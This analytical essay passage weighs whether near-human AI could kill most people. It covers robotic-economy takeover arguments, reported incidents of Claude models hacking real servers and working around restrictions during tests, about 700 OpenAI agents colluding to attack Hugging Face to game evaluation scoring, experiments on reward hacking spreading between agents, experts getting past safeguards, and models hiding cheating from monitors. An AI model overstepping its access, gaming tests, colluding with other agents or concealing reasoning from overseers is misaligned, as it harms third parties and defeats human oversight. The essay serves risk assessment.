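Contributors to online forums on AI risk have considered how an AI might kill everyone without extreme intelligence or exotic technology. One argues that it would first need an economy run by robots, including mines, power stations, chip factories and robot factories, because without one, killing everyone would destroy its own means of survival. RAND's researchers reached a similar conclusion about extinction.

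The contributor thinks this requirement gives people some protection. A robotic economy would take time to build and be hard to hide, and until it was finished people could cut off the electricity or bomb the data centres. Others reply that the AI would not need to hide it. Companies would buy the robots because they were cheaper than workers, governments would welcome the growth, and by the time anyone became suspicious, switching the robots off might harm people almost as much as the AI.

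That reply makes sense, but the change it describes would take many years and leave many chances to set limits. In that time, developers would probably also build far more capable AI, and the danger would then come from those systems.

Another objection is that a few robots could survive a catastrophe, salvage parts and gradually build more. Sceptics on the same forum answer that the supply chains for modern chips are too complex to rebuild from scrap. They also suspect that each robot built from salvage would be less reliable than the one that made it. Others ask why an AI that could pay or control people would kill them at all. That may be the most practical question for a system no more capable than skilled humans, since it could find willing workers far more easily than it could build a new industrial economy.

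Robots were still a long way from replacing those workers in 2026. In Asia Times that year, the economics writer Noah Smith called robotics "still fairly rudimentary" and expected AI to need humans as its agents in the physical world "for years to come". He thinks AI would have to control every stage from mining to chips to robots before it could safely do without people. Scharre told the Council on Foreign Relations that robots would not be building and launching other robots on their own in the near term.

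Smith's judgement is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, but it fits the evidence from AutoDNA, the automated laboratory where people still do some work by hand. A laboratory is much more orderly than a mine or a storm-damaged power line. If robots still need help there, they are probably far from being able to maintain a power grid.

Smith adds that an AI advanced enough to control the physical world would probably prefer peaceful coexistence, since smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. That seems a weak reason for confidence, because rich societies with many highly educated people also built the world's nuclear arsenals.

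### When the killer need not survive

The argument from dependence assumes an AI that wants to keep running and understands what it needs. It offers little protection against a system that makes a mistake. In *Slopworld 2035*, warning software that mistakes balloons for missiles can start a nuclear war without any plan for what happens afterward. Dependence on people also wouldn't stop an AI that cared only about finishing some task before anyone could switch it off.

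AI's need for human workers would not stop people who used AI to kill, either. Some terrorists are willing to die, and a leader who is losing a war may care more about revenge than about who repairs the power grid. Governments have always depended on other people's labour, yet Cold War nuclear planners prepared attacks that could have brought down the societies they were defending. An AI that helped launch such an attack might lose power within weeks, but the missiles would land within the first hour.

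## Whether AI systems would attempt or assist mass killing

An AI could contribute to mass killing by trying to kill people, by pursuing some other aim and accepting deaths as a side effect, or by obeying a person who wanted people dead.

A system that aimed at mass death would have reason to hide it, so its good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that it is safe. Researchers have to look for evidence that is harder to fake, such as slips or the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Indifference to side effects is easier to observe, because it should show up in ordinary work whenever finishing a task would harm somebody. To test whether models would obey an attacker, researchers can ask them for dangerous help and count the refusals. But the average refusal rate matters less than whether any capable model complies, since an attacker needs only one.

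### What models have done unasked

In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, an account of actions Claude should not have taken on real websites. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and reached data their owners had restricted. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, according to Fortune, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

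Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four others, which it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In those, Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during hacking tests. Its instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet. Claude might therefore have done no harm in any situation it knew to be real. Anthropic tested this by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation. It reports that Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm.

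Working around a restriction or breaking into a computer to finish an exercise is very different from seeking mass death. In all four incidents Claude kept trying to solve the exercise, and in some it tried to stop. None of these reports describes a model that wanted anyone to die or expected its actions to kill.

The incidents are more relevant to whether an AI system would kill people as a side effect of pursuing its task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them partly to "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". A system with that tendency could be dangerous if it controlled weapons and its task were to win a war. In simulated nuclear crises, models often chose limited nuclear strikes when the scoring rewarded aggression. But a model that will break into a computer to finish a task might still refuse to kill one person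 for it, and few tasks other than fighting a war would endanger billions of people.

Anthropic found frontier models taking harmful actions in simulated scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. It has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. Such scenarios can show that a model is capable of making a harmful choice, but they are a poor guide to how often it would do so in ordinary use.

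Cheating can also be a sign of wider problems. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on a 2025 Anthropic paper about reward hacking, or getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. An experimental model trained on real coding tasks began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to. This is a reason to take cheating seriously, but sabotaging a safety tool is far less extreme than trying to kill people.

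### Why METR judged the risk low

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's outside assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well.

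Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light, and they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have a severe, hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It rates Anthropic as only "somewhat likely" to be able to prevent a catastrophe if they did. The argument therefore depends heavily on the models not having this misalignment.

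METR's reason for calling the risk low is less reassuring for an AI that already controls weapons, since it would not need the skill to seize them. Other weaknesses, such as poor planning over long periods, would still limit such an AI.

The ratings have also become slightly worse. In 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, put the risk that misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document. Capabilities may not stay limited for long. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from AI that automates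 research, but thought the July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Would many copies act together?

Karnofsky's argument from numbers assumes that the copies share a hostile aim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 300 million copies has a 1% chance of being hostile. If the copies vary independently, about 3 million will be hostile, and the others could help people stop them. If every copy is the same, the expected number is still 3 million, but there is a 99% chance that none is hostile and a 1% chance that all 300 million are.

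The largest known case of unplanned cooperation between AI agents happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. Cotra called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases, according to Defense One (2026).

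Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete properly, so they looked for a way to pass by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought the cheating research would be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Of the 533 agents that had been communicating for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly took part.

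This supports the argument from numbers. Nobody told the agents to cooperate, yet hundreds of them divided up the work, and a single agent gave out about 10% of all assignments while it was active. But they were all trying to pass a test, and SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that 95% of the participants ran the same research model, which OpenAI used only internally and without the usual cybersecurity guardrails. Cooperation should be easiest under those conditions, and harder between models from rival developers or for an aim that gave each agent no immediate benefit.

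The agents' cooperation also sometimes broke down into conflict. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents never achieved their main goal, a general way to fool the scorer, during the period they studied. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done anything much more harmful. In each of Anthropic's four incidents, by contrast, a single copy of Claude acted and never tried to coordinate with other agents.

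### How cheating spreads between agents

Controlled experiments can show more clearly how one agent influences another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program that automatic tests would check, but one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail that test, or stop and report the fault.

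In most experiments, agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Vaid varied what the record contained and whether it labelled a cheat as accepted or rejected. The results below come from several experiments with one OpenAI model.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record, labelled accepted | 94% |
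| The same kind of record, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat in the record after an AI reviewer had checked it and nearly always rejected it | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

Small changes had large effects on how often agents cheated. When single agents read one sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. In a similar experiment without that sentence, 4 of 68 did. How a model behaves alone is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves in a group.

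In the networks, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. After three further rounds, the share of cheaters reached 30% when the honest agents were silent but stayed at 12% when they posted warnings. In a separate experiment with smaller groups, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 when there was one and 2 when there were two. Warnings were much less effective once the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record.

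Agents did not always keep cheating. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rate fell from 70% to 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

These results make it plausible that a bad practice could spread quickly through a large population of agents, but they don't show that a goal of killing people could. All the tasks were programming problems, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat himself. The agents may also have copied the cheat partly because it showed them how to pass a test that correct code always failed. A plan to kill people would offer them no such benefit and would probably conflict much more strongly with their training.

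The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setting. If models respond differently to the same influence, a group of different models would be harder to turn against people than copies of one model.

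### Would models help someone who asked?

A person who used AI to kill could give every copy of a model the same instructions, so the copies would not need to develop a shared aim. The main protections would then be the model's refusal to help and filters that block dangerous answers.

Leading models with full safeguards usually refuse requests for help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people. But the UK's AI Security Institute has found that experts can still get past those safeguards.

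Even a very high refusal rate lets some dangerous requests through. If people made 10,000 seriously dangerous requests in a year and models refused 99.9% of them, they would answer ten. Most of the people who got those answers would probably fail in the laboratory, and a single answer is rarely enough to make a weapon. The example also assumes that safeguards work as intended, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an eleven-month gap in the company's filters for chemical and biological dangers that Anthropic had not noticed earlier.

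Some people do seem to try to misuse AI for biological weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic has "seen and blocked potential attempts" to do so with its models. This weakens the hope that people who want to kill would never think of using AI. The word "potential" matters, though, because a company that sees only a conversation may not be able to tell a serious plan from curiosity or legitimate research.

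Anthropic could block those attempts because the users were working through its service. That protection is missing with open-weight models, which anyone can download, because people can run them on their own computers, where the developer can't see the requests. They can also change the models so that they no longer refuse. A company can repair a gap in its own service's filter, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

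The danger from misuse therefore depends more on how capable the least-protected model is than on how well the best-protected one behaves. If the best open-weight models stay only months behind the best private ones, an ability that first appears in a model with strong safeguards will soon be available in one without them.

Refusals by public chatbots are also weak evidence of how an AI under military control would behave. Armed forces use lethal force as part of their work, so a government would probably not accept a system that refused every order to kill. Developers already remove some protections for particular purposes, and the Claude models in Anthropic's hacking incidents were running without their usual cyber safeguards. A military system could be trained to refuse illegal orders, but the government that controlled it would decide which orders counted as illegal. Obedience is therefore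 the most worrying of the three routes for AI short of superintelligence, because it requires only a leader willing to give the order, with no hidden aim or failure of training.

### How much present good behaviour proves

People who distrust good behaviour in tests point out that a dangerous model might behave just as well as a safe one. How much a test result should reassure anyone depends on how likely a dangerous model would be to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden hostile aim, and that a harmless model passes a test 99% of the time. If a hostile model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is hostile to about 2%:

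(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 2.2%

If the hostile model recognises the test and passes 95% of the time, the chance falls only from 10% to 9.6%:

(0.1 × 0.95) ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 9.6%

Repeating the test would hardly help, because a model that recognised it once would probably recognise it again. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to seize control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but she says it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game those tests. Anthropic acknowledges in its own report that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their tendencies might change suddenly as they grow more capable.

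Real power would also be a new situation for a model, since no published test has given one actual control of nuclear weapons. Vaid's agents changed their behaviour after reading one sentence about how a test worked, so good behaviour in an office may not carry over to a war. An AI that wanted to kill most of humanity would have no reason to try before it had the means.

The best reply is that models near human level don't seem very good at hiding what they are doing. The agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote openly about cheating, even while some of them tried to falsify records of their actions. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, reports that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". A model that wanted to kill billions of people would have to keep that out of an enormous amount of written reasoning, even though similar models readily reveal much smaller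 offences. A superintelligence might manage that, but a system about as capable as a skilled person seems less likely to.

Researchers also have a large record of model behaviour to examine. After finding the four hacking incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts may have given the model no chance to do anything similar. In its first search, the company checked about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet during a hacking test, and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. Neither figure estimates how often a model with weapons would misuse them. But the lack of any sign of a wish for mass death, across so much varied work, is meaningful evidence that such a wish is not common in present models.

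Good behaviour is therefore better evidence against a hidden wish to kill than against the other two routes. A model with no such wish could still accept deaths in order to finish a task, or obey someone who wanted people killed. The evidence from written reasoning may also become less reliable. Vaid describes earlier research in which developers used a monitor to penalise models whose reasoning revealed cheating. Under strong pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped writing about it.
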